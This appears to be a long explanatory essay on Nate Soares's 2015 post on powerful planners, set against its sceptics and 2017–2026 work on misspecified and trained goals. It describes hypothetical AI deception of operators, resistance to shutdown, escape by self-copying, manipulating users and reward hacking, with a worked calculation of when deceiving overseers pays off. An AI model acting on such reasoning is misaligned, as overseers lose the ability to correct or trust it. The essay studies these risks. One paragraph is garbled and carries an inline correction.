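# Nate Soares's "Powerful planners, not sentient software": the 2015 argument about what makes AI dangerous, and how it has held up

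## 2014 and early 2015: the argument over evil robots

On 18 August 2015 Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a short blog post titled *Powerful planners, not sentient software*. He argued that the danger from advanced artificial intelligence comes from capable planning software aimed at the wrong goal, and that such software can do great harm without being conscious or malicious. The post came late in a public argument that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had started a year earlier with his book *Superintelligence*. Much of that argument was about whether machines could become evil, a question that Soares and Bostrom both thought irrelevant.

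Soares had been in the job for eleven weeks. That June, he introduced himself to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and described MIRI as an institute that studies "technical problems of long-term AI safety". Its staff wanted the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to go well. Since no such machines existed to experiment on, MIRI narrowed the task to machines that programmers build as new software, and left aside, for instance, computer copies of human brains. The institute was small, but its standing was rising. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), three research fellows joined that year, and Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, two well-known AI scientists, became advisors in June and July. MIRI also won some of the largest awards in a new grants programme for AI safety.

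A navigation app is a modest example of the kind of software Soares had in mind. It stores a map and revises it as traffic reports come in. The map is its world-model, an internal representation of how things are that a program updates with new data and uses to make predictions. The app then searches the possible routes for the fastest. Software that uses a world-model to search for actions leading to a chosen kind of future is a planner, and here the goal is an early arrival. If the app's makers also care about keeping cars away from school gates but wrote only travel time into the app, they have given it a misspecified goal, one that leaves out or distorts something they care about.

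A superintelligence would be a machine that far outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as feeling a toothache. A navigation app presumably has none. The description of a planner above leaves out experience, and some of the fiercest disagreement of 2014 was over whether one can ignore it when judging if a machine is dangerous.

### Bostrom's argument and the public version of it

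Yorick Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, traced the worry to Alan Turing's remarks of 1951 and to I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965. Bostrom added a long argument about how things might go wrong. Planning and scientific reasoning are worth money, so people will build machines that are good at them. Once a machine is good at computer science, it can take over the work of improving AI, and its abilities may then quickly surpass human ones. What it does with those abilities depends on its goal, and even a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers mean more digits, and people who might switch it off are a threat to the calculation, so the machine has reason to gather resources and remove the threat. These are instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help with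 another goal.

The AI in this story does not become conscious or angry. Bostrom also did not say that it would happen soon. In a 2013 survey, the most-cited AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070, and Bostrom thought they gave too little weight to later dates.

The argument reached most people second-hand. Stephen Hawking signed an article with Russell and two physicists that made similar points, and Elon Musk recommended the book. Musk also spoke of "summoning the demon", a phrase that a later reviewer in The New York Review of Books called sensationalist. In January 2015 MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* complained that readers learned that Hawking found AI scary but not why. By August, Soares was saying that the press spread the idea that AI "might spontaneously acquire sentience and turn against us".

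That description is a little unfair to the journalists, since the January piece had called most of the coverage surprisingly thoughtful, apart from the clichés. But the story of the machine that wakes up and rebels was circulating, and the best-known sceptics chose to answer that one.

### Brooks and Ng: too far off to worry about

Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In November 2014 he told everyone to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay that Robohub republished from his company's site. Brooks granted that machine learning had made real progress, but only in sorting inputs into classes and fitting curves to data. He argued that a program that picks out cats in videos does not know what a cat is, and that nothing in the technique gives a machine an intent or an overarching goal. He thought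 the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most volition anywhere. It can find its way around rearranged furniture and will circle over a dirty patch until the dirt is gone, but it does not know that people exist.

Brooks thought a "volitional" AI that could succeed at being malevolent would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could beat ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He thought each was much harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which engineers had only just managed after a century of flight. He estimated that such an AI was "most likely, centuries" away.

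Brooks made a confident forecast even though he cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on 95 past predictions of human-level AI as evidence that everyone is guessing. Sotala replied in a blog comment that the report supports doubt in both directions. Brooks's assumption that malevolence is the thing to fear matters more than his forecast. Any capable planner would need to understand the world and anticipate people, whatever its goal, and Brooks gave no reason to worry only about a malevolent one.

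Andrew Ng came to a similar conclusion with less theory. Ng had helped start Google's deep-learning project and was then running AI research at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February 2015 he told the news site Fusion, "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil." The interview is now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said computers were becoming more intelligent, which was useful in cars and search engines, but most of the people he talked to did not think they were on the way to "sentience and consciousness". He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but working on it now would be like working on overpopulation on Mars, and he was more concerned about jobs. That September he gave a technical reason in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015). He said nearly all the money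 in AI came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to match inputs to outputs, and that this is a very narrow way to learn.

Users of the forum LessWrong discussed the Fusion interview in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). One commenter pointed out that Ng had rejected the Hollywood picture and denied that the problem was close, but had not said whether a very intelligent machine could have just any goal. That, according to the commenter, was where MIRI and other experts really differed. The same commenter noted that Ng's Mars remark made a separate objection, that there was no open problem anyone could usefully work on.

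Ng has not changed his mind, but his reasons have changed. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge on Bloomberg TV in September 2026, and that in 2023 he had told a US Senate forum that the odds of human extinction from AI were about one in 10 million over a century. The day after his Bloomberg appearance, he explained his thinking in *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026), a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He could no longer base his case on how narrow the software is, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems. Ng called such agents relentless and, for now, unpredictable. He blamed faulty containment and monitoring, and expected sound engineering to make agents extremely safe. He also objected to reporters who treat software as a person, saying that if he dents a wall with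 a hammer, he is at fault, not the hammer.

Soares would not have disputed that last complaint. A dented wall is harm without malice, so Ng's argument no longer depends on the word "evil". The remaining disagreement is about how large such accidents can get and how hard they are to engineer away. In another letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them.

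### Searle: impossible in principle

For Brooks and Ng, evil machines were a very long way off. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that no digital computer could ever be one. His review of Bostrom's book, "What Your Computer Can't Know", ran in the issue of The New York Review of Books dated 9 October 2014. Searle was already famous for arguing that a program which shuffles symbols by rule does not thereby understand them, and the review applied the same idea to motives. The argument goes roughly like this:

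1. To fear that a superintelligence will destroy us by its own decision is to fear a machine with a malicious motive.
2. A malicious motive is a danger of this kind only if it is real. Behaviour that merely resembles malice is not enough.
3. Only a conscious being has real motives.
4. Computers are not conscious.
5. So superintelligent computers that rise up and kill us "all by themselves" are not a real danger.

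Searle anticipated the objection that the right behaviour is enough. He answered that it is enough for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess, where nobody need care whether the computer is conscious, but not for malice. He also allowed that a conscious human being could program robots to kill everyone in sight. Levine summarises the position in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*: computers have no will, so they endanger us only when people misuse them, as people misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Fire is an awkward example for Searle's side, because it has no will either and burns down many houses by accident.

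The support for the fourth premise is also open to doubt. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022) went back to the review and found that Searle relies on a comparison between a person and a laptop's spell-checker. The two plainly differ, but it does not follow that no computer of any design could have a mental state.

### The reply: look at what the planner does

One can answer Searle without settling any of that. The computer scientist Hibbard (2014) replied within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, arguing that the danger of AI comes from its behaviour and that a self-driving car can kill someone whether or not it has an inner life. MIRI's reply of January 2015 made the same point at length, against both Brooks and Searle.

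MIRI contrasted the film version of the story with Bostrom's. In the film version, a machine grows more intelligent and therefore more human, until it develops pride or resentment and rebels. In Bostrom's version, the machine only gets better at predicting and planning, and it keeps doing whatever its planning ranks highest, which may include treating people as raw material or competition. An invasive species wipes out its rivals in much the same way, without hating them, because it is good at taking limited resources.

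So MIRI denied the first premise. If the feared machine has no malicious motive, real or fake, Searle's conclusion does not follow even if he is right about motives, consciousness and computers. Bostrom had made the same point in the book. His definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the philosopher's word for the felt character of experience, and in a footnote he declines to assume that the machine has "true intentionality". Searle mentioned neither passage.

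Searle might reply that a computer cannot literally have a goal, since he denied computers agency and desires of every sort, as well as malice. MIRI's answer used his own example, Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Searle had insisted that Deep Blue does not really play chess, because it is conscious of nothing. But if you were stuck on a giant board while Deep Blue steered a robotic knight that could crush you, you would want to know which positions the program tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it counts as a chess player. Words like "goal" and "belief" are shorthand here, and the argument doesn't depend on them.

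This seems to me-free territory for Searle: nothing in his account of motives bears on where the knight lands.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph above is garbled. It should read: "Nothing in Searle's account of motives bears on where the knight lands."]

Consciousness could still matter if no machine can plan as well as a person without it. In that case, Searle's fourth premise would rule out the dangerous machine. MIRI admitted that it could not exclude this, since nobody knows what consciousness does for human thinking. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier proposed, in a passage quoted in the discussion that Forumite started, measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. His proposal separates intelligence from consciousness, but it does not show that a system without consciousness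 could produce such outputs.

MIRI's real-world example is weaker than its chess example. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades and lost $440 million in forty-five minutes. This shows that code can do expensive damage without ill will, which Brooks and Searle did not need to deny. Bostrom's argument, however, depends on a program that has the wrong goal but otherwise works very well. MIRI listed among the argument's assumptions that a mismatch between the intended code and the actual code need not incapacitate the machine, but offered no test of this.

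Ng's interview came out a month after this reply. His Mars comparison did apply to Bostrom's argument, since it was about when work is worth starting, but MIRI had already answered that a long wait is no comfort if a safe machine takes 250 years to build and an unsafe one takes 200. Ng's main objection was that he saw no way for ordinary software to become evil. He was right against the newspapers' story, but Bostrom's argument was about a machine that pursues the wrong goal. In August, Soares set out to reach readers who agreed with Ng about evil software, which gave them no reason to reject Bostrom's argument.

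## August 2015: what the post argues

Soares begins by quoting Ng's sceptical remarks to Fusion, which he endorses "wholeheartedly". He too sees few ways for software to turn evil on its own. He also dismisses the science-fiction idea of a cold, logical machine that concludes humanity is unworthy and ought to end. His more ordinary worry is that nobody yet knows how to program an intelligent machine to reliably do good things without unintended consequences.

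### King Midas and the two challenges

MIRI's post argues that the right story to have in mind is King Midas, not the Terminator. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food and his children. The magic worked perfectly, and the harm came from what he had left out of the wish.

Soares makes the same point about software when he writes, "You get only what you program." He means that planning software does not become conscious and start to love or hate once it is powerful enough. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had written in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical agenda, that machines would not automatically acquire fairness, compassion or a lust for power. The slogan suits software whose makers write down its goal. Soares did not take up the harder question of whether it suits software that acquires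 its goals in training.

The powerful system Soares has in mind has the same two parts as the navigation app, a world-model and algorithms that plan with it, but is far more capable. He wanted people to build one eventually, because a machine that could do science better and faster than people would be a "game-changer" for human and animal welfare.

The first challenge is to make the machine pursue its goal consistently, whatever the goal is, and the second is to make the goal safe and useful. In another post for that summer's fundraiser, MIRI explained why even the first is hard, using the example of a programmer who has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. If the goal were to maximise a score coming out of a box, programmers would know a brute-force method, although the machine's best plan would very likely be to open the box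 and alter the score. A diamond-maker has no such score. It has to find the carbon atoms in its own predictions and check how they are bonded, and it has to keep doing this after it learns that atoms consist of smaller things. Nobody in 2015 could write that program, even with unlimited computing power.

So the frightening example that follows describes a machine whose makers have already solved a problem that no one knew how to solve. Soares acknowledges this by introducing the second challenge with the words "If you can succeed at this". The 2014 agenda also listed a third challenge, building machines that cooperate while their programmers correct the inevitable early mistakes. Soares left it off the list in 2015, although his main example is largely about it.

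### The cancer-cure planner

Soares asks the reader to imagine a powerful planner that aims at futures with a cure for cancer. Its world-model may contain these facts:

1. The fastest route to a cure is to spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and to kidnap people for experiments.
2. Once its operators realise this, they will try to shut it down.
3. If they succeed, the cure will take much longer.

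The planner may then choose to deceive the operators until it can resist them, and only then build the laboratories and take the people. Deception is an instrumental goal here. The planner lies because doing so leads to an earlier cure than honesty would, not because it is hostile to its operators or values lying for its own sake.

To illustrate the ranking with invented numbers, suppose that honest research by the machine would take 20 years. The brutal route would take 6 years if the operators didn't find out in time. If they did, they would switch the machine off and the cure would take 30 years. If the machine's chance of getting away with it is p, the brutal route takes 6p + 30(1 − p) years on average, which is less than 20 when p is above about 42%. At 30%, the planner does honest research because the brutal route would take 22.8 years on average. At 90%, it takes the brutal route,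 which averages 8.4 years. Its goal is the same in both cases, and the operators could not have inferred from its good behaviour at 30% what it would do at 90%.

Soares's example is slightly inconsistent about the goal. He describes it as a future with a cure, but his reasoning about the *fastest* route and the *longer* wait assumes that the planner also wants the cure soon. A planner indifferent to timing would have no reason to avoid delay itself. It might still resist shutdown if it predicted that a cure would be less likely without it, which would repair the argument, but such a planner would have less reason to kidnap anyone. Soares also writes "may" at each step. He is describing a plan that would satisfy the goal as given, and he doesn't estimate how likely a real machine would be to find it.

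In an earlier version of the story, in the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein imagined a superintelligence that cures cancer by stealing resources, multiplying its laboratories and kidnapping test subjects, when its makers meant something like "cure cancer without doing anything bad". That version doesn't include shutdown or deception. The agenda discusses those separately, as incentives that most goals would give a capable machine, because people use resources it could use and may want to change its programming. Soares combined the story with these incentives in the blog post to show how an apparently kind goal can lead a machine to deceive.

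The agenda argues that a machine clever enough to understand what its makers meant might still not do it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, a planner might predict exactly how horrified its operators would be and use the prediction only to time its deception. Soares concludes in the post that someone has to program the machine separately to do what people mean, as opposed to what they said.

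The post is not based on an experiment. The closest thing in MIRI's writing from that period is a 2002 result, which both the agenda and the diamond post describe. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that improves designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillating circuit. The search found a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. This is decent evidence that a search can meet its goal in a way its designers never considered, and that a simulation containing only the features they thought relevant would have missed this design. It is not evidence about deception, because the algorithm had no model of Bird and Layzell.

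### Russell's missing variables

Soares supported the general principle with a long quotation from Stuart Russell. It came from a November 2014 discussion on the website Edge.org, which began with *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier argued that talk of machines taking over was a kind of religion, and that the real danger lay in whatever acts on the physical world. He reasoned that a cheap killer drone does the same damage whether a teenager or an algorithm directs it, so society should worry about the drone. That is sensible advice about drones, but the cancer-cure planner does its damage with laboratories, which nobody would think of restricting in advance.

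Russell argued that the danger comes from the machine's ability to make good decisions, as judged by the measure its designers gave it. That measure may not match human values, which are very hard to define. He added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, as in Bostrom's example of a machine calculating digits of pi. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes the same passage and summarizes the risk as high-quality decisions combined with imperfectly shared values.

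Soares then quotes a mathematical argument from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Russell argues that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell's next sentence, which Soares does not quote, compares this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

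An example with two variables shows how this happens. A machine divides 100 units of land between laboratories, L, and forest, F. Its goal is to make L as large as possible. People want both, and the value they get from the land is L × F.

| Laboratories / forest | Value to people | Loss against the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 2,500 | none |
| 60 / 40 | 2,400 | 4% |
| 75 / 25 | 1,875 | 25% |
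| 90 / 10 | 900 | 64% |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 100% |

If the machine overshoots the best split by d units, the value is (50 + d)(50 − d), or 2,500 − d², so the loss grows with the square of the overshoot. A weak planner that can get no further than 60/40 achieves 4% less than the best possible value. People might be delighted with it if the land started as nine-tenths forest, because the machine would have raised the value from 900 to 2,400. An unlimited planner with the same goal continues to 100/0, which reduces the value to zero.

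The result depends on three assumptions. First, laboratories and forest compete for the same land. If the laboratories could go on the seabed, the machine would have no reason to clear any forest. Second, the machine has no stopping point. If its makers had asked for 60 units of laboratory and no more, 40 units of forest would have remained. Third, people need both laboratories and forest. If they valued L + F instead, every split would be worth 100, so the machine could do no harm.

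Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, people care about n attributes of the world, the machine's goal rewards only some of them, and a shared constraint forces trade-offs. If the optimisation settles, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. That alone may be harmless. But if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad, and some unrewarded attribute can fall low enough to hurt people, then any fixed, incomplete goal eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off. They illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being but reward only two of these. Whichever two they choose, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

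The same model includes ways to avoid this problem. If the machine leaves the unmentioned attributes as they are, gains on its goal are real gains, but nobody has a reliable way to make it do that for a long and partly unknown list of attributes. Alternatively, people can keep updating the goal or switch the machine off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. They add that the machine must not hinder people from adjusting the goal, and the cancer-cure planner does hinder them. Russell's remark about self-preservation matters so much to Soares's argument because a missing variable is an ordinary engineering mistake only as long as the engineers can still correct it.

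Giving a machine a modest target may not make it safe. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that Russell's sentence is "not immediately obvious". A machine told to make as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world, while one told to make 15 could apparently just make 15. Suppose, though, that the machine loses points equal to the square of the difference between its output and 15. Its expected loss is then the variance of its output plus the squared difference between its average output and 15. Ordinary work brings the average to 15, but to shrink the variance, the machine has reason to build spare capacity, control its suppliers and remove people who might interfere. The algebra is right, but it doesn't show how strong that reason is. Each extra precaution reduces the variance less than the one before, so even a small penalty on effort or side effects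 might stop the machine early.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a proof that ties the danger directly to ability. It covers goals that score only outcomes and ignore how the machine brings them about. Before a very capable machine can safely pursue such a goal, the goal must contain a certain amount of information about human preferences. The designers would have to list many safe outcomes, because the machine probably can't reach any particular one. The information required is roughly the amount needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number they would have to list. For a machine that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues put this at millions or billions of terabytes. Under their conditions, a machine acting at random is harmless, because doing damage takes skill. They also proved that a machine with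 an imperfect goal can leave people better off than before if its abilities are limited enough, as the weak planner did with the land.

The enormous number comes partly from assuming that how people feel about one outcome tells us nothing about how they feel about another. Human preferences are much more regular than that, since someone who objects to one kidnapping will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups and people value the outcomes within each group alike. They argue that the number could remain huge, but leave a fuller treatment to later work. Their proof makes Soares's worry precise but doesn't show how hard it would be to describe a safe goal in practice.

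### Three quick fixes

Soares expects readers to propose quick fixes, and he responds to three. For each, he describes a bad plan that the fix would still allow. These plans show that the fixes fail as stated, though more careful versions might hold up.

The first is to unplug the machine. Soares replies that cloud computing is making this obsolete, and that it "fails completely" if the machine can copy itself to other computers over a network. This reply is too hasty, because a machine with a network connection would still need the skill to escape and somewhere to run, and its makers could keep it off networks altogether. The cancer-cure story contains a better reply. People unplug a machine when they notice that something is wrong, and a planner that predicts this has a reason to look harmless until unplugging no longer works. This applies even to an isolated machine, if it can fool the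 people watching it.

Another idea is to let the machine propose plans and leave people to carry them out. If its goal is a plan that human reviewers will approve and that will cure cancer if they follow it, the plan it chooses may look fine but exploit a predictable oversight in the review. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* makes the related point that this can happen without a malicious designer, because some terrible futures would pass any imperfect set of checks and an unconstrained search can land on one. Approval therefore does not prove a plan safe, and it is weaker evidence of safety the harder the machine has searched for plans that win approval. Soares shows that review can miss harmful plans, but not that it is useless. It still blocks every plan whose harm a reviewer can see, and it gives people time to think.

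In his third reply, Soares asks what goal a machine would have if it only answered questions. If its goal is to make you press a button marked "highly satisfied", it may give you a deceptive answer that you like. If you add that answers must be accurate, it may manipulate you into asking easier questions in future. The first point is strong, because pleasing people and informing them are different goals. The second holds only if the machine's goal includes its score on later questions, since otherwise it gains nothing from making them easier. Soares also assumes that a question-answerer is a planner that chooses its words for their effect on the listener, but one could imagine building it some other way.

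He ends with a reader who proposes yet another clever measure, and tells them that "now you've been drawn in" to the research problem.

### The footnote on conscious machines

In a footnote to the passage about the missing spark, Soares says that programmers could probably make a conscious AI. He says this would "greatly complicate the situation", because the AI would be a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, and people would have to weigh its preferences along with their own. He then repeats Ng's point that consciousness and intelligence are different things.

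This was a settled view at MIRI. The 2014 agenda defines an "aligned" machine as one that reliably pursues goals beneficial to humans. In the first footnote, Soares and Fallenstein qualify that definition, writing that they would not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or, "if we build them", of sentient machines.

Soares considers consciousness irrelevant to whether a planner is dangerous, but thinks it may matter a great deal to how people should treat the planner. He also writes as if an AI would be conscious only if someone had built consciousness into it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* questioned that assumption, arguing that human consciousness is presumably a physical process that evolved because it was useful, so something similar might be useful to an AI. In that case, the commenter said, it would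 be far from obvious that a future in which machines gradually replaced people was a nightmare. The commenter was frustrated to see people who worry about AI treat consciousness as irrelevant. The reply was that people at MIRI had thought about consciousness quite a bit and did not want anyone to ignore it.

### What the post takes for granted

Soares does not argue that anyone will build a superhuman planner, or say when. In an earlier post, he had made MIRI's case for taking the possibility seriously. He also treats the goal as a separate part of the machine, so that a programmer could replace "cure cancer" with another goal without changing the world-model or the planning. The navigation app works like that, but he gives no reason to expect it of every intelligent machine.

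The biggest assumption is that the planner has a single fixed goal and pursues it without limit. People rarely give each other instructions like this. A hospital that hires a cancer researcher sets a budget, expects the researcher to go home at night, and changes its priorities. Soares would probably count such limits among the "fiddly little constraints" that make human wishes so hard to write down, but a single cap on spending or effort is much easier to write than a complete account of human values. He needed to show that a superhuman planner would get round such a cap, but he doesn't attempt this in the post.

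He did not think the solution required a fixed goal. Near the end he says it looks possible to build machines that learn what their users intend and act on it, though it would take hard thinking to stop them from deceiving or manipulating people along the way. The agenda gives a simpler reason for caution. A machine that learned values from examples of happy people labelled "good" might conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build many smiling puppets.

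Even the 2026 proof assumes a fixed goal. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training a system early and then freeze it, so it is not explicitly optimising anything when in use. Some people worry that it might still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a system is safe.

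## 2017 to 2026: from goals written in code to goals acquired in training

In a talk at Google, transcribed as *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Soares replaced the cancer-cure planner with an example from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares imagines the spell as a planner whose goal is a score, 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Mickey also doesn't want to flood the room, but he left that out of the score, so the program has no reason to avoid it.

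The broom keeps pouring once the cauldron is full because, Soares says, the program maximises the *expected* score. If the program assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full, another bucket might raise that to 99.95%, in case there is a leak. The gain is tiny, but the program loses no points for using water, so it fetches the bucket. The machine told to make 15 widgets had the same problem, and the same remedy might work here. If the program lost a thousandth of a point for each bucket, the broom would stop, because this bucket adds only half of that to the expected score.

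Soares also explained why adding an off switch is harder than it sounds. Suppose pressing a button changes the program's goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended. If the expected score is higher for filling, the program has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it is higher for suspension, the program has a reason to get the button pressed. Programmers can adjust the scores so that the two are always equal, and then the program leaves the button alone. But it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will accept an update that deletes the button as unused code. Soares knew of no design that avoided both problems.

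The broom, like the planner of 2015, has a goal that somebody wrote. Later in the talk, Soares discussed systems that acquire their goals some other way. Natural selection shaped human brains only for passing on genes, yet people care about love, justice and good food for their own sake. He expected something similar if engineers trained an opaque system to do well on a measure. The system's goal would probably match theirs during training but differ in new environments, or once the system had many more options. He called checking for such a mismatch the most important part of the problem.

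### What training changed

In rough outline, companies now make language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, by arranging billions of numbers into a mathematical structure and using a fairly simple algorithm to adjust them over months while processing trillions of words (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). At first the adjustments make the model better at predicting the next word. Then people write examples of good answers for it to imitate, and compare pairs of its answers so that further training can favour the kind they prefer. The newest models also practise on problems with checkable solutions, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers.

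Engineers write the algorithm and choose the data, but nobody writes down the model's goal. The slogan of the 2015 post, "You get only what you program", describes this poorly. A model can behave in ways that programmers didn't write into it and can't fix by changing a line of code.

Engineers still choose a measure, such as a user's rating or a test that the code must pass, and it can leave things out just as Mickey's score did. A model may then learn reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares on the Clearer Thinking podcast, host Spencer Greenberg describes a program trained to collect points in a racing game. It drives in circles to exploit a glitch and never finishes the race. A coding agent could take a similar shortcut if it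 can edit the script that marks its work.

Training can also go wrong when the measure is reasonable. In Soares's example of flattery, users reward a chatbot with a thumbs-up, and a chatbot that tries to please can earn the same ratings as one that tries to help, especially if none of the users is close to a breakdown. The chatbot may have learned to please, which becomes clear only when it meets someone whose delusions it should not encourage. Soares admits that the line is blurry here, since one could also say that the ratings rewarded flattery.

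### Barnett: did GPT-4 solve half the problem?

By 2023 chatbots were good enough for people to ask whether MIRI had been wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that it had been wrong about one part of the problem. He observed that OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant, not just what they said, and he didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at tasks like filling a cauldron. He concluded that MIRI should probably consider alignment easier than it once did.

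Barnett's argument keeps three achievements apart:

- **Understanding:** the system has an accurate picture of what people value.
- **Value identification:** its makers have a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as people would.
- **Caring:** the system acts to bring the good outcomes about.

A system's understanding of human values is of little use to its makers on its own, because the system might lie about those values or stay silent. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 had gone further, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement close to an average person's. He said programmers could in principle use those judgements as the goal of another machine. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes. Many readers thought he was accusing MIRI of having said that AI would never understand human values. He later added a note at the top of the post saying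 that he wasn't, and asking readers to remember this above everything else in it.

By Barnett's account, which he called a rough caricature, MIRI usually replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care. Soares had written that most of the problem was "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than choosing what to point it at. On that view, GPT-4's good judgement is welcome but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

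Barnett went back to the old texts, including a 2016 paper in which Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and the Google talk, in which he had called the flooding broom a fairly realistic picture of AI. People at MIRI liked to quote the title of an essay by their colleague Rob Bensinger, "The genie knows but doesn't care". Barnett pointed out that the genie in that essay cares a great deal about the goal it was given, but not about what its makers meant. Bensinger acknowledged that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

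The 2015 post partly supports both sides. It named two challenges: making a machine pursue any goal consistently, and choosing a safe goal. The abstract of a March 2015 talk, *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, also lists them separately, so MIRI did not invent the problem of making a machine care about a goal after GPT-4 appeared. But nearly all the post's examples, from King Midas to the cancer cure, are about a badly chosen goal. A reader in 2015 would not have guessed that choosing the goal was the smaller share of the work. Barnett is right that MIRI presented both challenges as hard, and Soares is right that progress on one doesn't settle the other.

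It is less clear how much of value identification GPT-4 solved. Barnett asked only that its judgement be about as good as a person's, and argued that MIRI's own essays had set no higher standard. Such judgement is good enough for an adviser but may not be for a function that a powerful planner maximises. If the function wrongly approves one disastrous plan in 10,000, someone who asks about 20 plans will probably never see a mistake. But a planner that searches through a million disastrous plans will find about 100 that pass, and some of them may score higher than any good plan. Soares had warned in 2017 that the highest scores often lie in strange, extreme cases, which ordinary conversations with GPT-4 don't test.

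Barnett also argued that the complexity of human values shows only that a machine has to learn them, because nobody could write them all out. In 2015, Soares had suggested building a machine that would learn them. Ordinary training on text got surprisingly far towards that.

### "You don't get what you train for"

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose case rests on goals acquired in training. They write that AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers know how to run the training, but nobody can work out from 500 billion numbers what the system will do. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the modest sense in which a chess program "wants" to protect its queen. The system may come to want things its makers did not intend. In the same way, people evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food because it kept their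 ancestors healthy, then used their intelligence to invent ice cream and Doritos. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence with odd wants would rearrange the world to satisfy them, and people would die as a side effect.

The book's conclusion is much stronger than the one Soares drew in 2015, which was about what a planner *may* do. According to the book, everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

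Soares told Clearer Thinking that the fact that chatbots are mostly helpful, and more so with each generation, doesn't help decide whether they care about the right things. A system that cares about them would look helpful in training, and so would one whose odd wants happen to overlap with them for now. He therefore looks at cases where chatbots go wrong, such as when they have fed users' delusions. When asked in the abstract what to tell a user who shows signs of psychosis, chatbots answer that the user should get some sleep, but in real conversations some have told such users that they are the chosen one. If Soares describes these cases correctly, they are good examples of Barnett's distinction, since the chatbot can state the right answer but doesn't act on it.

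Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that the book offers parables where it needs evidence. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they are not neutral, but they had read the book closely. They noted that its main chapter on why training goes wrong has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but cites almost no research. The online appendix does list real incidents, including blackmail by a model in a test, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". The three answered that such behaviour is rare, and that it is human rather than the alien kind the book predicts.

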